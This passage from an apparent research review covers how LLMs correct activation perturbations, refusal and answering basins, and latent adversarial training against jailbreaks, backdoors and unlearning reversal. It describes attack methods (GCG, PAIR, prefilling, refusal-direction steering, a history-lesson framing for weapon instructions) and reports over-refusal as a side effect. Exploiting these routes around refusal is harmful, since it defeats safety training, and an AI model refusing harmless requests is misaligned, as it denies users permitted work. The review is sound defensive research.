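Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, revisited the question with stricter baselines. As candidates for meaningful directions, they mainly used contrastive directions. To make one for gender, they took at least 30 pairs of prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences. The strictest baseline was built the same way from unrelated prompts, so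 it differed only in lacking a shared concept.

They rotated the residual stream after an early layer and measured the change just before the last one. For an activation $a$ and a perturbation direction $d$, let $d_\perp$ be the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. Rotating by an angle $\alpha$ gives

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a\rVert\,\frac{d_\perp}{\lVert d_\perp\rVert}$$

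The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest $\alpha$ at which the median change over 30 short prompts exceeds a threshold. A small angle means the network is sensitive to that direction.

Some directions have a larger effect for reasons unrelated to meaning, so sensitivity alone would not show that the network is tuned to individual concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also compared each pair of directions with mixtures of the two. If the network responds only to the overall size of a perturbation, a mixture of wealth and gender should break the plateau as easily as either does alone. If it is tuned to the concepts, the mixture should have to be larger, because it matches neither one fully.

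An exponent $p$ records how much further. Let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the plateau-breaking angles of the two pure directions, and $\alpha$ that of a mixture. The angle $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture, from 0° for only the first direction to 90° for only the second. They fitted

$$\frac{1}{(\sin\alpha)^p} = \left(\frac{\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p$$

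to the angles they measured. When $p$ is 2, mixtures and pure directions are on equal terms. A higher $p$ means that the pure directions have a special status. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

| Direction | How the researchers obtained it | Mean $p$ | Median $p$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Candidate concepts from a tool that splits activations into many parts | 2.28 | 2.19 |
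| MELBO | Optimised to change later activations as much as possible | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random difference | Average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | Main axes along which activations vary | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| Random | Drawn at random | 2.03 | 2.02 |

The contrastive result held in five other models from different families. It also held when the researchers changed the layers, the measure of change or the source of the prompts. The mean $p$ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When they gradually turned contrastive directions into random ones, $p$ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. Their main model belongs to the Gemma family, which Janiak and colleagues had named as an exception, so that exception may depend on the version of Gemma or on how one moves the activation.

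An exponent of 2.3 is a modest effect. Take two equally sensitive directions and mix them evenly, so that $\varphi$ is 45° and both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ equal $\alpha_0$. The formula then reduces to

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{\sin\alpha_0} = 2^{\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{p}}$$

which is 1 for $p = 2$ and about 1.05 for $p = 2.3$. The mixture has to go only 5% further than a pure direction. A random direction, however, is a mixture of a great many concepts. For an even mixture of $n$ directions, the same reasoning gives $n^{1/2 - 1/p}$, which for 1,000 directions is about 1.57. Random noise would then have to go more than 50% further than a push along one concept. The last figure is an extrapolation, since Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the formula only to pairs.

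The true effect may also be larger than they measured, because a contrastive direction only approximates whatever the model uses. They checked this in a small artificial network whose concepts they knew exactly. The value of $p$ in that network was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately off target.

Sensitivity can vary far more between single directions than between pure directions and mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because sensitivities, measured by the change in next-token probabilities, varied by a factor of up to about 70. An attacker who searches for a sensitive direction could exploit that whole range.

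The interpretation is less certain than the measurements. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might reflect general robustness learned in training rather than the error correction the theory describes. The network might also pull activations back towards the region occupied by activations from real text, without treating any single direction as special. In preliminary work, they searched for the directions with the highest $p$ and found some that did not behave like concepts, so a high $p$ does not prove that a direction is meaningful.

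Under any of these explanations, the network damps generic noise more than movement along meaningful directions, which an optimised attack can use. The MELBO directions are the closest to such an attack, because they were optimised for the largest downstream effect. Their exponent was above 2, but the lower bound of its confidence interval was only 2.01. The refusal direction is probably also a meaningful direction. Arditi and colleagues computed it like a contrastive direction, from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests.

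A model that keeps refusing under random noise may still fail against a deliberately chosen perturbation of the same size, which limits what we can conclude from tests with random noise. Training on random perturbations may have a similar limitation, because it may mostly exercise a correction that the network already has.

### Basins for refusing and for answering

Correcting an activation towards a usual region helps only if that region is the right one. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an activation ends up in a different region. They describe their work as largely exploratory.

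Finlayson and colleagues took a circle of activations that passed through a real activation, sent all its points through a few layers, and checked where the points moved closer together or further apart. Points near real activations moved closer together, relative to those further along the circle. The researchers call such a region an attracting basin because slightly different activations within it become more alike.

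Between two real activations, they usually found a barrier where the layers pushed neighbouring points apart. Two artificial activations with the same averages and spread as real ones generally shared one basin, with no barrier between them. In three models, the height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones in 94% to nearly 100% of comparisons. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result with activations assembled from the parts that a sparse autoencoder finds. These had no plateaus around them, although some had behaved like real activations in a different test.

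A real activation usually grows somewhat longer at each layer. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B, these grew at an abnormal rate at first, then approached the normal rate over the following layers. The researchers think this suggests that the network moves unusual activations into more natural regions. But an artificial activation has no original value to return to, so the network can only be moving it towards something normal. If an attacker pushes a real activation far enough, the network may also move it towards something normal rather than back to its original value.

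The clearest example concerns refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Finlayson and colleagues first asked the model why the sky is blue and mapped the region around each activation in its answer along the refusal direction. The activations lay in one basin, and many had a second, shallower basin next to them on the refusal side. When the model refused a harmful request, the activations lay in the basin on the refusal side, and the shallower basin was on the answering side.

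They then asked about the sky again and shifted the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the activations of the later, unsteered tokens mostly lay in the refusal basin too. Researchers usually steer every token with a weaker push, but here one stronger push had the same effect.

This suggests that error correction can hold a model in a wrong state. Once a perturbation has carried an activation over the barrier, the layers that used to pull it back towards answering would pull it towards refusing, and would damp further small disturbances there. This is an inference from the geometry. Finlayson and colleagues did not separate that pull from the effect of the text, and a response that has begun as a refusal is likely to continue as one anyway.

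In their example, the model also shifts from answering to refusing, which is a nuisance but not a danger. A shift from refusing to answering would matter more for safety. Arditi and colleagues produced one by erasing the refusal direction throughout the network. That result doesn't show whether one push at one token would be enough, or whether the model would then stay in the basin for answering.

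An experiment with languages gives better evidence that the basins affect behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, and steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They compared a fixed steering strength, tuned in advance, with one adjusted for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the neighbouring basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, adjusting the strength produced 77.9% Chinese tokens, compared with 74.8% for the fixed strength, and 6.6% non-Chinese tokens, compared with 8.2%. The improvement is small but consistent. It also means that a map of the basins would help anyone trying to steer a model, including an attacker.

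### Recovery while the model is writing

The correction described so far happens between layers, while the model computes a single token. A model can also recover over many tokens, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it restarted its explanation of probability. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, meaning that the model recovers without outside help while the steering continues.

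They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and used directions from sparse autoencoders to steer the model towards an unrelated concept at every token it wrote. For each concept, they set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with about 90 without steering. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each one.

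Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of steered responses. Only about half of these restarts led to a better answer, so the rate of successful recovery was 3.8%. Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 stayed below 1%. McKenzie and colleagues cannot say whether size, design or training explains the gap. None of the models started over in 7,892 trials without steering, so the steering must have caused the restarts. How they made the steering direction did not matter much, since directions derived from random Wikipedia articles gave a rate of 3.6%.

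These rates count only open restarts, so they miss cases where the model drifts back to the subject without saying so. When McKenzie and colleagues had a judge score such cases, its ratings disagreed badly with a human's. Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than their standard strength. Stronger steering produced repetitive text, from which the model rarely recovered.

Part of the recovery is a response to the text, since an unsteered model also starts over when it has to continue an off-topic opening. It did so more often than the steered model, which started over in only 2 to 3% of cases on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The comparison somewhat understates the steered model's performance because it leaves out questions on which that model had corrected itself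 early. But a model can evidently detect that an answer has gone wrong without access to its own activations, and steering mainly makes the correction harder to carry out.

The improvement after the restart is harder to explain. In 447 cases of recovery, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three continuations under the same steering. A continuation with no preceding text scored 8.7, one that followed an on-topic passage of matching length scored 30.4, and the text the model actually wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. Having relevant text to build on therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the particular wording of the correction or from something inside the network that counteracts the steering.

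There is some evidence that specific internal components contribute to the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 sparse-autoencoder components whose activity differed between relevant and irrelevant answers. Switching them off lowered the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off randomly chosen similar components did not. Only about half of the 26 were more active when the text was off topic, so as a group they do not simply detect irrelevant text.

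Developers can make restarts more common, but not always more effective. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track whenever its answer drifted raised its rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same. The model had apparently learned to produce the words of a correction without getting better at correcting itself. The training did not include steering, and adding it might have changed the result.

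Learning to notice steering seems to be separate from learning to resist it, and can even make a model more vulnerable. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes models that learned to report when someone had steered them and towards which concept. The best detected up to 95.5% of steering towards concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms. On a test of factual questions, steering affected these models 4 to 25 percentage points more than it had before the training. Their rate of compliance with harmful requests also rose by 22 percentage points when nobody was steering them.

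Resistance to steering hinders both attackers and safety-minded developers because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the model cannot distinguish between them. At a recovery rate of 3.8%, neither group would notice much effect, but the rate rose when the model was instructed to stay on track.

These experiments don't show how models respond when the steering concerns harmful content, and there is reason to doubt the protection would carry over. The restarts they studied followed text that had clearly gone off topic. If an attacker steers a model into answering a harmful request, the answer is on topic, so the most obvious cue for a restart is missing. The model would have to detect that it should have refused, and the steering may have suppressed its ability to do so.

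## How latent adversarial training works and what it achieved

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations during training, whereas the experiments so far disturbed models that were already trained. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) attack the activations because this may expose failures that nobody would find by searching through prompts. They write that they do not have in mind an attacker who can edit activations, and researchers don't usually use LAT to guard against one.

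### From a forum proposal to a training method

Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn discussed the idea behind latent adversarial training in posts from 2019 to 2022, which Casper and colleagues acknowledge. An early forum proposal described it as a contest between an Agent, the model in training, and a Surgeon, which can edit the Agent's activations. The concern was a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Testers cannot write that prompt because they do not have the solution. But if the network contains a switch between good and bad behaviour, the Surgeon can flip it directly, and training can then penalise the resulting behaviour.

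An unrestricted Surgeon would always win, so the proposal suggested keeping it out of the last few layers, letting it edit perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each edit. Later work kept the size limit but largely dropped the other two restrictions. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, perturb layers as late as the 30th in a 32-layer model.

One reader objected that the training might push a model to scramble its internal computation until the Surgeon could find nothing useful to edit. Another replied that a model could hardly do this on purpose, because it knows little about its own activations and has little control over them. This does not fully answer the objection, since training changes the weights whether or not the model intends anything.

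### The objective

To write the method down, split the model at the layer under attack. Let $f_{\theta_1}$ be the layers up to that point and $g_{\theta_2}$ the layers after it, with weights $\theta = (\theta_1, \theta_2)$. Casper and colleagues train the model to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

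Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is the desired output, and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation added to the activations for that input. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the desired output a low probability. $\epsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation, and $p$ specifies how to measure that size (with $p=2$, it is the vector's ordinary length). The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Standard adversarial training has the same form but adds the perturbation to $x_i$.

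This version is untargeted, because the attack pushes the model away from the right output without aiming for any particular wrong one. Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted. For each request they supply a harmful answer $\tilde y_i$ as well as a refusal $y_i$, and the attack looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

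The model then learns to produce $y_i$ with $\delta_i^{*}$ in place. For jailbreaks, both sides also try to make the other side's preferred answer unlikely. If $P$ is the probability of an answer under the perturbation, the two losses for one request are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(\tilde y_i)-\log\big(1-P(y_i)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(y_i)-\log\big(1-P(\tilde y_i)\big)$$

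### One training step

A step of targeted LAT goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of harmful requests as far as the layer under attack.
2. Add a perturbation to the activations at the prompt's tokens, run the remaining layers and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$.
3. Move the perturbation a little in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}$. If it is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$. Repeat several times.
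4. Hold the perturbation fixed, compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}}$ and update the model's weights to lower it.
5. Remove the perturbation and train on harmless requests, so that the model stays useful.

The third item is projected gradient descent. With step size $\eta$, each repetition computes

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big),\qquad \Pi_\epsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)$$

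Sheshadri and colleagues tried two methods to preserve the models' performance. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on ordinary conversations. For Llama-3, they penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They found that the KL penalty generally preserved performance better.

They also settled on attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own cap. Many later papers do something similar. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models from leaking information, attacks four layers with 8 repetitions and a cap of 2. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) attacks four layers and the word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with 16 repetitions and a cap of 6.

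Researchers haven't agreed on how to choose the cap. Casper and colleagues found its size hard to interpret. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, doubt that a search within a fixed distance covers the representations that matter. The perturbation experiments give some support to that doubt, because perturbations of equal length can have very different effects depending on their direction.

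Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, limit the increase in the model's loss instead of the size of the perturbation. They look for the largest perturbation that raises the loss by no more than a fixed amount, and treat it as a kind of paraphrase of the prompt. Training on such perturbations improved the worst result across rewordings of a question by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. LAT can therefore make a model more consistent as well as safer.

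### Trojans and unforeseen attacks

Casper and colleagues tested whether untargeted LAT could fix failures that developers had no examples of. They planted trojans (backdoors) in an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7B-chat. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data in three ways: with standard adversarial training, with LAT, and with random latent perturbations of the same size as LAT's. For the text models, standard adversarial training perturbed the word embeddings, so the experiment compared perturbing the start of the network with perturbing a slightly later layer.

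In the image classifier, LAT gave the best robustness at every level of ordinary accuracy. The researchers summarised the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy as the area under a curve. LAT improved that area 68% more than standard adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural objects. In the text classifier, it was about 1% for both human-written attacks and trojans.

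The results for Llama-2 were mixed. The researchers trained it on a mixture of good and bad text containing eight trojans, each a keyword followed by a nonsensical reply, and then fine-tuned it on good text only. They did this with two datasets, using the same trojans in both. LAT removed the trojans better than standard adversarial training on one dataset but worse on the other. With some settings, all three methods entrenched the trojans.

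These comparisons may slightly overstate LAT's advantage. The researchers tried attacking several layers and kept one that did well on both ordinary and robust performance, a choice that standard adversarial training does not involve. They also report that LAT was less predictable and took more effort to configure. They did not test LAT against jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues did. They started from refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and added attacks on the word embeddings and on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. These are their results for Llama-3-8B:

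| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success: plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (gradient search for trigger words) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
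| GCG (gradient search for a suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Training compute, relative to refusal training | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The combined method did at least as well as refusal training alone against every attack, but it lowered the original model's MMLU score by 2.5 points. Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to PAIR.

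The combined method also needed little compute for a form of adversarial training. It used 9 times the compute of refusal training, while R2D2, a method that searches for adversarial suffixes during training, used 6,558 times. The gap was smaller in practice, where the combined method took about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. On Llama-2-7B, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

It is less clear how much of this is due to LAT, because the Llama-3 experiment did not test training with embedding attacks alone. In the Llama-2 experiment, that training cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, so LAT could reduce them by only a few more points. Adding LAT also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, to 0.586, from 0.622 with embedding attacks alone and 0.633 in the original model.

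The measured success rates also depend on which automated judge is used. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 8.9% with one judge and 54.0% with another. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some responses by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successes" were false alarms, even with the stricter judge. Both judges ranked the training methods in broadly the same order, so the comparisons are more reliable than the rates. The researchers also jailbroke the trained model with a chatty question that presented a request for weapon-making instructions as school history.

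Giving the training attack a target seems to improve robustness. In the same set-up, untargeted LAT did less harm to general performance than targeted LAT and made models nearly as robust to most attacks, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG.

### Backdoors and unlearning

The strongest results concern backdoors. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to answer harmfully whenever a secret keyword appeared. They assumed the defender knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not the keyword. The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

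DPO alone barely weakened some of the backdoors and slightly strengthened one. Adding LAT weakened them much more. A separate model scored the responses, giving safer ones higher scores. In one case, the average score with the keyword present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In most cases, adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

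LAT greatly weakened the link between the keyword and the harmful behaviour but probably did not remove it. The same LAT model scored 4.3 when the keyword was absent. For another backdoor, the score after LAT was about 0 with the keyword and 3.9 without it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT for unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge from a model. As the model learned to forget a text, the attack searched for perturbations that would bring it back. In one experiment, they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and an automated judge rated how familiar it still seemed with them from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the story, the rating was 0.116 after ordinary unlearning and 0.039 with LAT. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.6% to 43.9%.

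The other experiment concerned hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The original model, Zephyr-7B, answered 62.5% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Gradient ascent, one of the unlearning methods, lowered this to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% when combined with LAT.

The researchers then tested how easily the knowledge came back by briefly retraining each model on two examples of the text it was meant to forget. Accuracy rose to 63.0% for the model without LAT, slightly above the original, and to 55.4% for the model with LAT. Across both subjects and two unlearning methods, this retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost accuracy without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT slowed the relearning, but most of the knowledge must still have been in the model, because two examples could not have taught it that much biology.

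### Training on random perturbations

Finding the worst perturbation takes most of the effort in LAT, so random perturbations would make training easier if they worked as well. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* describes a method that uses them, called layer-wise adversarial patch training. The researchers added random vectors to one layer at a time while models responded to harmful requests. They kept the cases in which a refusal turned into a harmful answer, then fine-tuned each model to give its original refusal despite a random vector at the layer where the failure had occurred.

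The method gives each random vector the same mean and spread as the activation it disturbs, and therefore the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the activation, so adding it turns the activation by about 45 degrees. The plateaus in GPT-2 small ended at around 40 degrees. If plateaus in these newer models are similar, the training makes larger changes than the small errors a network already corrects.

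After 20 training steps, the researchers blended the new weights with the old ones to limit the loss of general ability. They then measured the attack success rate on held-out cases, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours. The success rate fell from 57% to 22% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 29% to 9% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 1 to 4 points in these three models.

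These gains were measured against further random vectors. When the researchers used the gradient to choose the direction of a vector of the same size, the attack success rate at the most vulnerable layer of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 41% to 82%. Casper and colleagues compared the two more directly by training on random and on optimised perturbations of equal size, and the optimised ones usually gave the better trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance. Random perturbations seem to be a partial substitute that takes less compute.

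### How LAT compares with newer methods

By 2026, LAT had become a standard baseline for new defences. Researchers who propose a rival defence have a reason to make LAT look weak, but they also test it on models and measures that its inventors did not use.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that targeted LAT is too narrow. It always pushes the model towards the kind of harmful answer in its training data, whereas real jailbreaks also use role play, computer code or other languages. Their method needs no harmful answers. It perturbs an early layer in many directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and measures the average change $c_k$ that each one causes at a deeper layer. It then chooses the directions that maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix $C=[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Since

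$$\lVert C\rVert_*\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert c_k\rVert_2$$

with equality only when the changes are all at right angles to one another, the search favours changes that are both large and different. It also favours perturbations that the layers in between fail to correct, because a perturbation that they cancelled would leave little change at the deeper layer.

The researchers tested seven jailbreaks, scoring responses from 0 (harmless) to 100 (fully harmful). The table shows each model's average score across the seven and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it refused.

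| Model | Harm score: original | Harm score: targeted LAT | Harm score: target-free | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: targeted LAT | Over-refusal: target-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6% | 21.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0% | 38.4% | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 4.2% |

LAT still removed more than half of the harm on average. Three other latent-space methods did slightly better than LAT on Qwen and Mistral and about the same on Llama. But LAT was weak against a jailbreak that disguises requests as code. On Qwen, it lowered the jailbreak's score only from 23.3 to 19.9, while the target-free method lowered it to 6.3. LAT also had the highest over-refusal of all the methods on all three models.

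The diversity of the directions seems to explain much of the improvement. In a further test on Qwen, Chen and colleagues trained on only the 64 most dissimilar of their 512 directions and got about the same robustness as with all 512. Training on one targeted direction gave less robustness.

Merzouk and colleagues report much more over-refusal. On a harder set of harmless requests, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53% and the LAT version refused 99%. A model that refuses nearly everything suspicious will also resist jailbreaks. Their own method applies LAT to 66 statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people", whereas standard LAT used 4,947 harmful requests and more than 165,000 harmless ones. It trains the model to disagree with the statements while a perturbation pushes it to agree. The attack success rate was similar to that of standard LAT, but over-refusal was lower, at 66%.

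The two studies used different test requests and training, so neither gives a single figure for how much LAT makes a model over-refuse. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no over-refusal, with Llama-3 complying with 99.8% of harmless requests after LAT. GPT-4 wrote these requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the original model complied with all of them, so the test was probably too easy to detect over-refusal.

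The loss of usefulness also varies widely between models. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) applied LAT to four models and tested 12 jailbreaks. Their safety score is 100 when no response is harmful. A language model rated the fluency of the responses to harmful requests.

| Model | Safety | Fluency | Following instructions | MMLU |
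| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 100.0 → 95.2 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 100.0 → 86.1 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 99.8 → 100.0 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The Llama model became almost perfectly safe, but it largely lost its ability to follow instructions and often answered harmful requests with garbled text. Qwen kept nearly all its abilities, but its safety improved much less. Gemma-2-9B lost 55 points on following instructions but less than 2 on MMLU, so MMLU scores alone would not have shown most of the damage. Earlier reports that LAT has few side effects relied heavily on MMLU.

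Some of the damage may come from the settings. Assogba and colleagues describe one perturbation cap and one set of layers for all four models, though a cap that is mild for one model may be severe for another. Their stated objective also has no term for harmless requests. If they trained without one, we would expect larger side effects than Sheshadri and colleagues saw. Merzouk and colleagues avoided such damage by stopping LAT as soon as general ability began to fall, but accepted a higher attack success rate.

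LAT can clearly make models much harder to jailbreak with modest training compute, but the gain depends on the type of jailbreak. Models trained with it also often refuse more harmless requests or follow instructions less well. All of these training experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### What the scores leave out

None of the scores in these studies records whether the later layers compensate, because attack success, over-refusal and accuracy all describe the finished text.

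One version of LAT depends on such compensation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* perturbs layer 4 of a Pythia-1.4B text classifier but trains only a small module at layer 12. The layers before that module do not change, so any robustness the model gains must come from correcting the perturbation from layer 12 onward.

A low attack success rate does not show that a model learned what its trainers meant to teach. Merzouk and colleagues also trained models on personality statements with shuffled or reversed answers. Attack success eventually became low in those models too, although their general ability suffered badly.

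Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT would remove the circuitry behind harmful behaviour, and they write that their results support this hypothesis but do not confirm it. Easley and Farquhar suspect that ordinary safety training often leaves a model's representation of a harmful request intact and only diverts the response at the last moment. If LAT did the same, its outcome scores could be just as good as if it had removed the circuitry.

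To find out, researchers would have to look at the layers in between. To build their attacks, Chen and colleagues already calculate how far a perturbation at an early layer moves the activations at a deeper one. Comparing that distance before and after training, for the same perturbation, would show whether the layers in between had learned to cancel it.

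## What a lower training loss can mean: a theoretical analysis

Suppose LAT has lowered a model's loss, so that the model now refuses harmful requests despite an optimised perturbation $\delta$ at layer 8. The model computes its answer from $h+\delta$, where $h$ is the layer's activation before the perturbation. The earlier layers can help only by producing a different $h$, because only the layers after the attack can respond to $\delta$.

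Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss on the answer computed from $h$. The worst small push points along the gradient of the loss, so for a small cap $\epsilon$

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(h+\delta)\;\approx\;\mathcal{L}(h)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_h\mathcal{L}(h)\rVert_2$$

A model can lower the first term by refusing more firmly, or the second by making its answer less sensitive to $h$. The approximation gets worse as the cap grows, so a model can have a small gradient and still fail badly somewhere within the cap.

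### Five ways to lower the loss

The objective rewards compensation most directly, because later layers that cancel part of $\delta$ reduce its effect on the answer. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* gives evidence that compensation alone can provide much of the robustness. It trains only a small module, placed at or after the attacked layer, that replaces a few dimensions of the activation with a learned function of the whole activation. In a film-review classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the module had 0.0066% as many parameters as the full model, yet it cut the success rate of GCG, a gradient-based suffix search, from 97% to 15%. LAT on all the weights cut it to 2%.

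The paper also proves that if such a module returns every attacked activation close to its original value, only a small disturbance reaches the next attention layer. But its attack tests measured classifications, so the module may have worked in some other way, such as by strengthening the evidence for the correct label.

An attack on a late layer leaves fewer layers that can compensate for it. The latest layer that Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed has only two layers after it, so if a model withstands a strong attack there, compensation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

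A stronger original signal also lowers the loss, because the cap limits the perturbation's length, not its size relative to the activation. A perturbation of length 6 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 10 by 31 degrees, but one of length 20 by only 17 degrees. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) warns that a model could make capped perturbations insignificant by learning very long word embeddings, and normalises the embeddings to prevent this. *Steerable by Design* (2026) addresses the same problem in evaluation by setting the size of each perturbation as a multiple of the model's typical activation length.

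Longer embeddings do not necessarily protect a model against adversarial prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They proved an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input. The bound falls as training allows larger embedding perturbations, which helps explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects against attacks on text. The bound also depends on how much the embedding matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and is lower when the stretching is neither too strong nor too weak. One reason too much stretching could hurt is that the matrix also stretches the attacker's changes to the input. The transformer has only one attention layer, so we can infer little from the proof about compensation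 across many layers.

Extra independent signals force the attacker to split the perturbation among them. Suppose any one of $n$ signals is enough for refusal, the signals are orthogonal, and suppressing each takes a perturbation of length $s$. Suppressing all of them then takes a perturbation of length $s\sqrt{n}$, so four signals require twice the length that one does. A signal can also bypass the attack. When LAT perturbs only the prompt's tokens at one layer, the answer's tokens can attend to the unperturbed prompt in earlier layers. Perturbing the embeddings as well would prevent this.

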